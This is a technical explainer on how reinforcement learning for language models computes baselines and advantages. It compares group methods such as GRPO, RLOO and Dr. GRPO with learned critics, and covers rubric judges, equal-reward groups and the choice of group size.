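# Group-relative advantage and learned critics in reinforcement learning for language models, and whether comparison within a group helps on unverifiable tasks

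## What are rewards, baselines and advantages in language model training?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives that output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that outputs with high rewards become more frequent. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to answer questions by imitating example answers. Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own attempts, including the bad ones.

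A reward means little by itself, because seven out of ten is a good score on a hard question but a disappointing one on an easy question. Training algorithms therefore subtract a reference value, called the baseline, from the reward and learn from the difference, called the advantage. Most methods calculate the baseline from the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, or use a second model that predicts the reward. Researchers disagree about which source is better, and about whether comparing responses is especially useful on tasks where nobody can check the answer.

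### Sampling, scoring and updating

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and repeats until it draws a token that ends the response. The probability of a complete response $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of these steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

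Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Researchers also call a sampled response a rollout. In agent tasks, where the model searches the web or runs code between stretches of writing, one response includes all the turns.

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The algorithm samples one or more responses to each from the current policy, obtains a reward $R(x,y)$ for every response, usually only once the response is complete, and then changes $\theta$ slightly. The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average over all the responses the policy might give. There is an obstacle, since a reward often has no slope to follow: a software test passes or fails, and nothing in that verdict indicates how to alter billions of parameters. The policy gradient gets round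 this by differentiating the policy's probabilities and leaving the reward alone:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

For each sampled response, the gradient estimator computes the direction of parameter change that makes the response more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results over the samples. This works because the expected reward is the sum over responses of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$, where only $\pi_\theta$ depends on $\theta$. The gradient of $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so the gradient of the expected reward is also an average over responses, which sampling can estimate.

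In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the update as a direction that makes an action more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the action was. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the direction splits into one term for each token. The update makes the tokens more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. REINFORCE, the earliest policy gradient algorithm, applies this update almost unchanged.

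### Why training subtracts a baseline

The formula is right on average, but an algorithm has only a few samples to work with, so its estimate can be very noisy. For example, a policy might give just two responses, A and B, each half the time, which a judge scores at 8 and 7. If a single parameter controls the choice, so that the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, then sampling A produces an update of +4 and sampling B an update of −3.5. The average, +0.25, correctly favours A, but every individual update is more than ten times that size and half of them point the wrong way. Subtracting 7.5 from both scores removes the noise, because sampling A then gives 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 and sampling B gives −0.5 × −0.5 = +0.25.

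The average did not move, and this holds in general. Let $b$ be a baseline that does not depend on which response the policy happened to sample. Its contribution to the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

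The last step uses only the fact that probabilities add up to one. The baseline can be random. If it is independent of $y$ given the prompt, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations, and the second of these is zero. The update can therefore use the advantage $A = R - b$ in place of $R$ without changing its expected value.

The independence condition requires that, **given the prompt, the baseline be statistically independent of the response whose reward it adjusts.** If the baseline varies from token to token, it must be independent of the current token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. According to *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), the baseline may use earlier tokens, a reference answer, or other independently sampled responses and their rewards, but not later tokens of the same response, that response's own reward, or feedback that the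 response goes on to produce. The paper adds that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a baseline that violates it may still do no harm. But if the baseline is the response's own reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

Rewards that depend on other samples can also break the condition. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical argument for subtracting the average reward of other samples assumes that each reward depends only on its own response. A bonus for differing from the other samples violates that assumption. Changing one response changes the other samples' rewards and therefore the baseline, which changes the expected update.

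An independent baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but it can still add noise. In the example above, subtracting 20 would give updates of −6 and +6.5, which still average +0.25 but scatter more widely than the raw scores did. Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shows roughly which baseline is best. The variance of an estimate is its mean square minus the square of its mean. A valid baseline doesn't change the mean, so it can lower the variance only by lowering the mean square. If we approximate the size of the gradient term as independent of the reward, the best baseline is the number $b$ that minimises the average of $(R-b)^2$, which is the expected reward for the prompt. Lehmann notes that this choice gives almost the lowest variance possible, despite the approximation.

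When the baseline is the expected reward, the advantage measures how much better or worse an answer scored than expected. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the policy solves a problem nine times in ten. A correct answer then has an advantage of +0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. On a problem that the policy solves one time in ten, the advantages are +0.9 and −0.1. Without a baseline, wrong answers would contribute nothing to the policy update, and a correct answer to the easy problem would count as much as a correct answer to the hard one.

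The proof also implies that any such baseline can reduce noise in the updates but cannot change the objective, which the reward determines. If a judge overrates flattery, the expected update favours flattery, whatever independent baseline the algorithm subtracts.

The algorithm can only estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does this by sampling a group of $K$ responses to the same prompt and averaging their rewards. Lambert explains that leaving a response's own reward out of the average keeps its baseline independent of that response. The alternative is a critic, a second model that learns during training to predict the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually uses a critic and converts its predictions into advantages with a formula called generalized advantage estimation.

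A critic can be inaccurate and still be a valid baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues observe that when the algorithm subtracts the critic's prediction from the observed reward, a poorly trained critic makes the updates noisier, but they are still correct on average.

### Two meanings of credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out what deserves credit or blame for a reward. In language model training, the term covers two different problems.

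Subtracting a baseline from the reward shows which responses turned out better than expected, but a single reward at the end of a response does not show which tokens, steps or tool calls made it better or worse. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in models that answer questions about images. A response with a good reward may contain the words that justify its answer alongside stock phrases and unsupported explanations, and giving every token the same advantage reinforces them all equally. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that REINFORCE and GRPO, in their basic forms, both apply one advantage to every token.

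Uniform credit is crude, but it does not bias the update. If a stock phrase is equally common in good and bad responses, training pushes its probability both up and down, and over enough samples the pushes cancel. Uniform credit does add noise, which matters more as responses get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, puts a typical response at about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Agents write far more, averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one software engineering setup. If a wrong tool call on the third turn of such a run spoils the result, dozens of sound actions after it share the same penalty.

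The choice of baseline affects both problems. A group's average reward gives every token in a response the same baseline. A critic makes a prediction from each partial response, so its baseline can differ from token to token. This is the main theoretical argument for using a critic.

### Where rewards come from

The simplest source of reward is a checker, a program that applies a fixed rule. It may compare a final answer with a known solution, run software tests, or verify a derivation symbolically. The reward is often just 1 or 0. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

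Where no such rule exists, developers can train a reward model, a model that learns to score responses from people's or AI systems' preferences. The training data consist of pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label for the better of the two. In the most common version, which Lambert sets out, the model gives each response a score $r$ and the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$ is

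$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't affect the fit. Because each pair shares a prompt, that constant could differ from prompt to prompt. The zero point of a reward model's scale is therefore arbitrary, which is one more reason to subtract a baseline before training on its scores.

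A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives instructions to grade responses, with no need for a special scoring model. It can give one response a pointwise score, say from 1 to 10, without sight of any other, or it can look at two responses and pick the better. Many developers also hand the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that usually belongs to the particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such a list into a reward by asking the judge whether the response meets each criterion $c_j$ and taking a weighted average:

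$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad c_j \in \{0,1\}$$

They weight essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall at 0.9. For example, the rubric for a medical question might have one essential criterion (send the patient to emergency care), one optional criterion (ask how long the symptoms have lasted) and one pitfall (false reassurance). A response that meets all but the optional criterion earns 1.9 / 2.2, or about 0.86. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric, decides how to weigh the criteria, and gives a single score.

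This second version did best in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9 per cent when trained on a judge's bare score from 1 to 10. Showing the judge a reference answer raised that to 31.7 per cent, and using a rubric that another model had drafted with the help of a reference answer raised it to 35.9 per cent. A rubric drafted without the reference reached only 32.0 per cent, so a good part of the gain came from the reference answer rather than the checklist format. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded the final test, which may inflate all of these scores. The method also improved results on a multiple-choice science test, where an answer key limits that problem.

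### Verifiability as a matter of degree

An unverifiable task is one with no mechanical check of success, such as writing a story, giving advice or compiling a research report. The line between verifiable and unverifiable tasks is not sharp. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is formally a rubric with a single criterion, "the answer matches the key", which a program can check. Real tasks fall at many points between that case and a pure matter of taste. For a medical answer, a judge can decide with some confidence whether it names the right drug, but whether its tone suits a frightened patient is more subjective.

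Even on tasks that have a checker, it doesn't capture everything of value. A software test covers only the cases its author thought of. In mathematics, faulty reasoning can lead to a correct final answer, and a pass-or-fail reward gives that answer the same score as one reached by sound reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, gives this as a reason to use rubrics even where the correct answer is known.

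Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call tasks with rubric rewards "semi-verifiable" and hold that no human or machine can judge perfectly whether a response meets a criterion. They tested how much this imperfection matters by training small models on medical, legal and financial tasks with different judges, then grading the results with three stronger judges. Judges that agreed more with the stronger ones did not reliably produce better models. On the full medical test, for instance, a model trained with one judge scored 0.37, while a model trained with a judge that agreed less with the stronger ones scored 0.46. Very weak judges could still make a model worse, and the smallest model fell well below its starting point after training with one of them. The three graders were also language models, so the scores measure how well the trained models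 satisfied other judges, which is often the closest available substitute for correctness on a semi-verifiable task.

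## How does a group of samples produce an advantage?

A group method calculates its baseline the same way whether the rewards come from a checker, a reward model or a judge. GRPO is the best-known group method, and the most similar methods differ from it by only one or two terms in the formula.

### GRPO step by step

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 mathematics questions. At each step the algorithm draws a batch of questions and samples a group of $K$ responses to each one from the current policy. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64, with at most 1,024 tokens per response. A reward model then scores every response without sight of the others. From the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$ the algorithm computes a mean and a standard deviation,

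$$\bar R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(R_j - \bar R)^2}$$

and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

Every token of the response receives this same number. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

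Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the adjusted policy divided by its probability when the algorithm sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1, which keeps one batch from changing the policy too much. Clipping matters only if the algorithm makes several updates from the same responses. Shao and colleagues made one update per batch, so the ratio was 1 and the update was the policy gradient with $A_i$ as the multiplier.

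The last term is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning. $D$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how much their probabilities differ. Standard PPO subtracts this penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO keeps it separate so that the advantages depend only on the reward model's scores. The training raised the model's accuracy from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, which contains competition problems, and from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems.

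### The leave-one-out baseline

The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it breaks the independence condition for a baseline. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, use an estimator that avoids this, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which they credit to Kool and colleagues (2019). Each response's baseline is the average reward of the other $K-1$ responses:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

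In practice the violation hardly matters. The rewards in the group add up to $K\bar R = R_i + (K-1)b_i$. Dividing by $K$ and subtracting the result from $R_i$ gives

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

Including a response's own reward in the group average therefore multiplies every advantage in the group by the same factor, which is 7/8 for eight responses. A slightly higher learning rate cancels the effect. The difference would matter in a run that mixed group sizes, because prompts with smaller groups would carry less weight.

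### What Dr. GRPO removes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, propose a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It deletes the division by $\sigma$ and the division by response length, which leaves the mean-centred advantage

$$A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i - \bar R$$

Suppose a policy answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The leave-one-out baseline is 1/7 for a correct response, because one of the other seven is correct, and 2/7 for a wrong response.

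| Method | Advantage | Each of 2 correct responses | Each of 6 wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | $R_i - \bar R$ | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | $R_i - b_i$ | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| GRPO | $(R_i - \bar R)/\sigma$ | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In every row, the advantage of a correct response is three times as large as that of a wrong one and has the opposite sign, and the advantages add up to zero. For this prompt, the three methods differ only in scale. Their differences appear when responses vary in length or when a batch contains prompts of varying difficulty.

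Length matters because it depends on the response. For a fixed baseline $b$, the algebra behind the policy gradient gives

$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\frac{R-b}{T}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\frac{R-b}{T}\Big]$$

so an algorithm that divides by length pursues a high average of $(R-b)/T$ instead of a high average reward. A correct response contributes more to that average if it is short, and a wrong one does less damage if it is long. With an advantage of −0.25, a wrong answer of 100 tokens contributes −0.0025, while one of 1,000 tokens contributes −0.00025.

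Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both at first, but under GRPO they kept growing after reward gains slowed. Wrong answers to the test problems were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. They also found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, so this bias does not depend on using groups.

### The same update as a sum over pairs

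In all three methods the reward model or judge scores each response alone. Nevertheless, the update compares responses with one another in a precise sense. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show this for the leave-one-out version. Write $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the direction of parameter change that makes response $i$ more likely. Since $R_i - b_i$ is the average of $R_i - R_j$ over the other responses, the update for the prompt is

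$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}(R_i - b_i)\,s_i = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}(R_i - R_j)\,s_i$$

Each pair of responses appears in the double sum twice, once as $(R_i - R_j)s_i$ and once as $(R_j - R_i)s_j$. Adding the two terms together gives

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}(R_i - R_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

For each pair of responses, the update moves the policy towards the one with the higher reward and away from the other, in proportion to the difference in reward. Statisticians call such an average over all pairs in a sample a U-statistic. Dividing by $\sigma$ rescales the whole sum without changing the pairs' relative weights.

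Of the 28 pairs in the example, 16 contribute nothing, because one contains both correct responses and 15 contain two wrong ones. The other 12 each push towards a correct response and away from a wrong one.

Two independent responses are enough for an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. The expected value of $\tfrac12(R_1 - R_2)(s_1 - s_2)$ is $\mathbb{E}[R s] - \mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$. Because probabilities sum to one, $\mathbb{E}[s]$ is zero, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[R s]$, the policy gradient. A larger group averages over more pairs, but the pairs share responses, so the 28 pairs from eight responses reduce variance much less than 28 independent pairs would.

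The pairwise form shows that reward errors shared by every response to a prompt cancel out. If a judge scores every response two points too high, the differences stay the same and so does the update. A reward model's arbitrary zero point cancels in the same way. Relatedly, Shao and colleagues remark that group-relative advantages suit reward models because those models also learn from comparisons. But the benefit is not exclusive to groups, because an accurate critic would also subtract any constant shared across a prompt. Errors that favour some responses over others do not cancel. If a judge gives long answers an extra point, that point enters every comparison between a long answer and a short one.

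The comparison is also only a subtraction after the scoring, so it adds no information beyond the individual scores. A judge that reads two responses side by side might notice a difference that it would miss when scoring them one at a time, but a group baseline does not require side-by-side judging. Such judging would be a change to the reward, and the algorithm could combine it with any baseline.

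### Groups with equal rewards

If all the responses in a group have the same reward, every difference is zero and the rewards produce no update. GRPO's formula then divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero (*SCOPE-RL*, 2026). If the algorithm includes a KL penalty, the penalty still applies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 MATH problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. On these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update.

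For right-or-wrong rewards, a policy with success probability $p$ produces such a group with probability

$$p^K + (1-p)^K$$

In a group of eight responses, the chance that all are wrong is about 10 per cent at a success rate of $p = 0.25$ and 66 per cent at $p = 0.05$. A weak starting point can stall training altogether. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model of about 1 billion parameters solved only 0.08 per cent of GSM8K questions under a prompt without examples, often printing answer tags with nothing between them. At that rate, 99.4 per cent of groups of eight contain only wrong answers. Adding three examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3 per cent, enough for 80 per cent of groups to contain both right and wrong answers.

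Equal-reward groups are common on ordinary training data too. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, each with a success rate from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated that 44 per cent of groups of eight would have equal rewards, and drawing groups from the recorded attempts gave 43 per cent. The share can grow during training as the model learns to solve more of the prompts. When Xu and Ding (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, the share of samples in equal-reward groups rose from roughly 60 per cent to over 80.

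These groups contribute zero to the gradient, which wastes computation but does not bias the leave-one-out estimate. Averaged over all possible groups, the estimate still equals the policy gradient. The algorithm does lose information that a baseline from outside the group could use. If a critic predicts a 30 per cent chance of success and all eight responses fail, each response gets an advantage of about −0.3. A group baseline gives each of them zero, because it is computed only from the group's own rewards and cannot show that the whole group did worse than expected.

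One remedy is dynamic sampling, a feature of the GRPO variant DAPO. It samples more prompts than the batch needs and discards the groups with equal rewards. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that the model must still generate every discarded response in full. Xu and Ding calculate that a prompt needs on average $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ responses to produce at least one success and one failure. That is three responses at $p = 0.5$, about ten at $p = 0.1$ and about 20 at $p = 0.05$. Discarding groups also changes the objective slightly by giving very easy and very hard prompts more weight than their average update would warrant.

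Judges and reward models with finely graded scores rarely produce exact ties, so this problem is less visible on unverifiable tasks. But the scores there may differ for no good reason, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that worse.

### What the standard deviation does to easy and hard prompts

Bay and Yearick work out the size of the update for right-or-wrong rewards. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average direction $s_i$ of the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ that of the wrong ones. Leaving aside clipping and division by length, the update for a prompt with $k$ correct responses is

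$$g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sigma(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(K-k)}}{K}$$

When four of a prompt's eight responses are correct, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. When only one is correct, as on a hard prompt, the standard deviation is 0.33. Under Dr. GRPO the multipliers are 0.25 and 0.11, so the hard prompt gets 44 per cent of the weight of the evenly split one. Under GRPO they are 0.5 and 0.33, so it gets 66 per cent. An easy prompt with seven correct responses gains the same amount. Liu and colleagues call this extra weight on hard and easy prompts a difficulty bias. The evenly split prompt still produces the largest update under both algorithms.

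Unlike the factor $(K-1)/K$, $\sigma$ varies from prompt to prompt, so no learning rate can cancel it. Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of the average success rate. With very large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so it weights each small improvement in a prompt's success rate by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weight is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5 or 95 per cent of the time. A model that solved every prompt would maximise both objectives, but they differ in which prompts the model improves on first and which it favours when it cannot improve on all of them.

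The effect is modest with groups of ordinary size. Bay and Yearick simulated training with groups of eight on 6,000 prompts whose starting success rates came from Big-Math. Prompts with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent accounted for 17.0 per cent of the total update under GRPO and 14.3 per cent under Dr. GRPO. The quarter of prompts that started out hardest ended with an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Each prompt in the simulation had its own single parameter, so progress on one prompt could not help or hurt another, whereas in a language model it could. Some of the gap may also come from step size, because $\sigma$ is always larger than $\sigma^2$ here.

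Measurements from language model training show an effect of similar size. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which also used groups of eight, found that the average value of $1/\sigma$ was about 17 per cent higher for a set of hard prompts than for easy ones, counting only steps on which the rewards differed. The hard prompts averaged 2.14 such steps per run and the easy ones 5.26, a much larger difference than the one caused by dividing by $\sigma$.

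Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences between graded scores. If a judge gives two essays 7.1 and six others 7.0, the division produces advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if two had been right and six wrong. Subtracting only the mean would give +0.075 and −0.025. If the 0.1-point gap comes from randomness in the judge's sampling, GRPO still weights it as heavily as a real difference in quality. Training on the responses' ranks would also discard the size of the gap.

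### The costs of sampling and waiting

A group of $K$ needs $K$ generations per prompt. These are not all overhead, because each response is both a training example and part of the baseline for the others, as Ahmadian and colleagues point out. Grouping does reduce the variety of prompts, since 512 responses cover 512 prompts when sampled singly but only 64 in groups of eight. Group size also matters because generation takes up much of the training time. *RollPacker* (2025) found that it took about 70 per cent of each training step in mathematics, coding and judge-scored tasks on 32 GPUs.

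Response lengths also vary widely. Three quarters of the responses in *RollPacker*'s tasks were shorter than roughly 755 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, but the longest ran to 16,000. Advantages can't be computed until every response in the group has a reward, so the slowest response delays the rest. Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing*, measured how often a group's longest response exceeded the median by more than a quarter. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, this happened in 3.9 per cent of groups of four, 14.1 per cent of groups of eight and 31.4 per cent of groups of 16.

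Training time also rose, from 4.05 hours with groups of four to 16.49 hours with groups of 16. Khan and colleagues used the same set of prompts in every run, so the run with groups of 16 generated four times as many responses and took about four times as long. Every step waited for the slowest of 64 responses regardless of group size, so the increase does not measure the time spent waiting for larger groups to finish.

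This is typical of synchronous training, in which the policy does not change until the whole batch is complete. *TIDE* (2026) puts the idle time at up to 30 per cent of GPU-hours, and *TAILROLL* (2026) puts it at 17 to 57 per cent of the time that the hardware spends on generation. A method with a critic would also have to wait for the batch, so not all of the idle time is due to the group baseline.

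Groups add a delay in asynchronous training, where generation and updates run at the same time. A method with a critic can compute a response's advantage as soon as the response is finished, but a group method must wait for the rest of the group. The policy keeps updating during the wait, so, as Venkatraman and colleagues note, the responses come from an increasingly outdated version of the model. In *SPO++*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider the wait an especially serious problem for agents that use tools, because these agents' runs are long and vary widely in duration.

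Xu and Ding illustrate the possible loss of time with a simulation that uses invented durations. In one group, most responses took less than 133 seconds, but the slowest took 508 seconds. They also compared two ways of filling a batch of 24 from 48 simultaneous attempts. Taking the three fastest groups of eight took 486 seconds, while taking the 24 fastest individual responses took 112 seconds, a 4.35-fold speed-up. However, if the faster procedure discards the slow responses, the model learns mostly from tasks and approaches that finish quickly.

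Some of the waiting time can be used to compute gradients, because the directions $s_i$ don't require the whole group as the mean and standard deviation do. *ThunderSync* (2026) computes each response's gradient once that response is complete, and combines the gradients with the right weights when the last reward arrives. The update is mathematically the same, but the policy still cannot change until the group is complete.

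Despite these drawbacks, a group method has the advantage of needing no critic. Shao and colleagues describe the usual critic as a model comparable in size to the policy and a substantial burden on memory and computation. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory under PPO: the policy, the reference model, the critic and the reward model. Only the policy and the critic are trained, so the critic needs memory for gradients and optimiser state as well as for its own parameters. A checker can replace the reward model, and dropping the KL penalty, as Liu and colleagues do, makes the reference model unnecessary. PPO is then left with two large models, the policy and the critic, while GRPO needs only the policy. The saving matters most when responses are short and finish at about the same time, and least for agents whose runs differ in length by minutes or hours.

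## Does the baseline have to come from a group, and how large must it be?

A group average only estimates the prompt's expected reward, and its accuracy depends on the number of responses. For right-or-wrong rewards and a policy with success rate $p$, the leave-one-out baseline is the average of $K-1$ independent outcomes that each have variance $p(1-p)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(b_i) = \frac{p(1-p)}{K-1}$$

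At $p = 0.5$, the standard error (the typical size of the mistake) is 0.19 for a group of eight and 0.13 for a group of 16, so doubling the group removes only about a third of the error. If the algorithm generates 512 responses per step, doubling also cuts the number of prompts from 64 to 32.

Even the larger error does little harm, because the response's own reward is noisier than the baseline. The two are independent, so their variances add up:

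$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i - b_i) = p(1-p) + \frac{p(1-p)}{K-1} = p(1-p)\,\frac{K}{K-1}$$

The variance would be $p(1-p)$ if the baseline were the exact expected reward. A group of two doubles this variance, a group of eight increases it by 14 per cent, and a group of 16 increases it by 7 per cent.

A small group can be worse than no baseline on hard prompts. Under Lehmann's approximation, the noise in the update depends on the mean square of the number that multiplies the gradient term. For a raw reward of 0 or 1, that mean square is $p$, which is smaller than the variance above whenever $p < 1/K$. When a policy solves a prompt one time in 20, nearly all the rewards are already zero, and subtracting the average reward of seven other responses adds slightly more noise than it removes.

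### The best group size for a fixed number of responses

Zhou and colleagues derived a formula for the trade-off between an accurate baseline and a wide range of prompts, and Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, refined it. For a batch of $B$ prompts with $K$ responses each, the mean squared error of the estimated gradient is

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BK} + \frac{c_3}{BK(K-1)}$$

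Here $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt, $c_2$ is the noise that would remain within a prompt even with an exact baseline, and $c_3$ is the extra noise from estimating the baseline. For a fixed number of responses $N = BK$, the error becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(c_1 K + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{K-1}\Big)$$

The first term grows with $K$, because larger groups leave room for fewer prompts, and the last term shrinks. The error is smallest at

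$$K^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

This optimum does not depend on $N$. Zhou and colleagues also show that as groups grow, the group baseline becomes as good as one that uses each prompt's true expected reward.

Gong and colleagues measured the ratio $c_3/c_1$ on five datasets after 150 training steps, using only the last four of the 28 layers in models from the Qwen2.5 family. The table gives the best group size for each dataset and how much larger the error would be, by the same formula, with groups of two, eight or 64 than with the best size.

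| Training data | $c_3/c_1$ | Best $K$ | Extra error, $K=2$ | Extra error, $K=8$ | Extra error, $K=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 4 | 20% | 20% | 420% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6 | 47% | 1% | 134% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7 | 50% | under 1% | 87% |
| GSM8K | 291 | 18 | 73% | 4% | 10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507 | 24 | 78% | 6% | 4% |

The error changes little over a wide range of group sizes. With groups of eight, it is within 6 per cent of the optimum on four of the five datasets. Groups of 64, the size Shao and colleagues chose for DeepSeekMath, raise the error slightly on the two collections of real mathematics problems but greatly on the three synthetic tasks, where gradients differ more between prompts relative to the other noise.

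The best group size also changes during training, so Gong and colleagues set it from a separate pilot batch, which they generate at the start, at steps 25 and 50, and every 50 steps after that. Because $c_1$ is small, a sampled estimate of it can fall to zero or below, and the formula then gives no finite group size. They therefore add a penalty for uncertainty that holds the group size down. The procedure lengthened training by 7 to 10 per cent.

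Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on DAPO's mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over ten benchmarks. Fixed groups of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 scored 40.8, 43.7, 44.2, 41.4 and 44.5 per cent, and the adaptive method scored 45.1. Group size doesn't plausibly explain the dip at 32, so scores probably vary by two or three points between runs by chance. The adaptive method's lead of 0.7 points over groups of 64 is therefore weak evidence. The results on GSM8K and the synthetic tasks are firmer because they average five runs, and the adaptive method generally did better there.

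The formula describes a plain policy gradient with a leave-one-out baseline. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is another reason to prefer larger groups, because small groups underestimate the standard deviation on average and so shrink the update. Bay and Yearick calculate that about 10 responses bring the update within 5 per cent of its large-group size when the success rate is 50 per cent, but that it takes about 70 when the success rate is 5 per cent.

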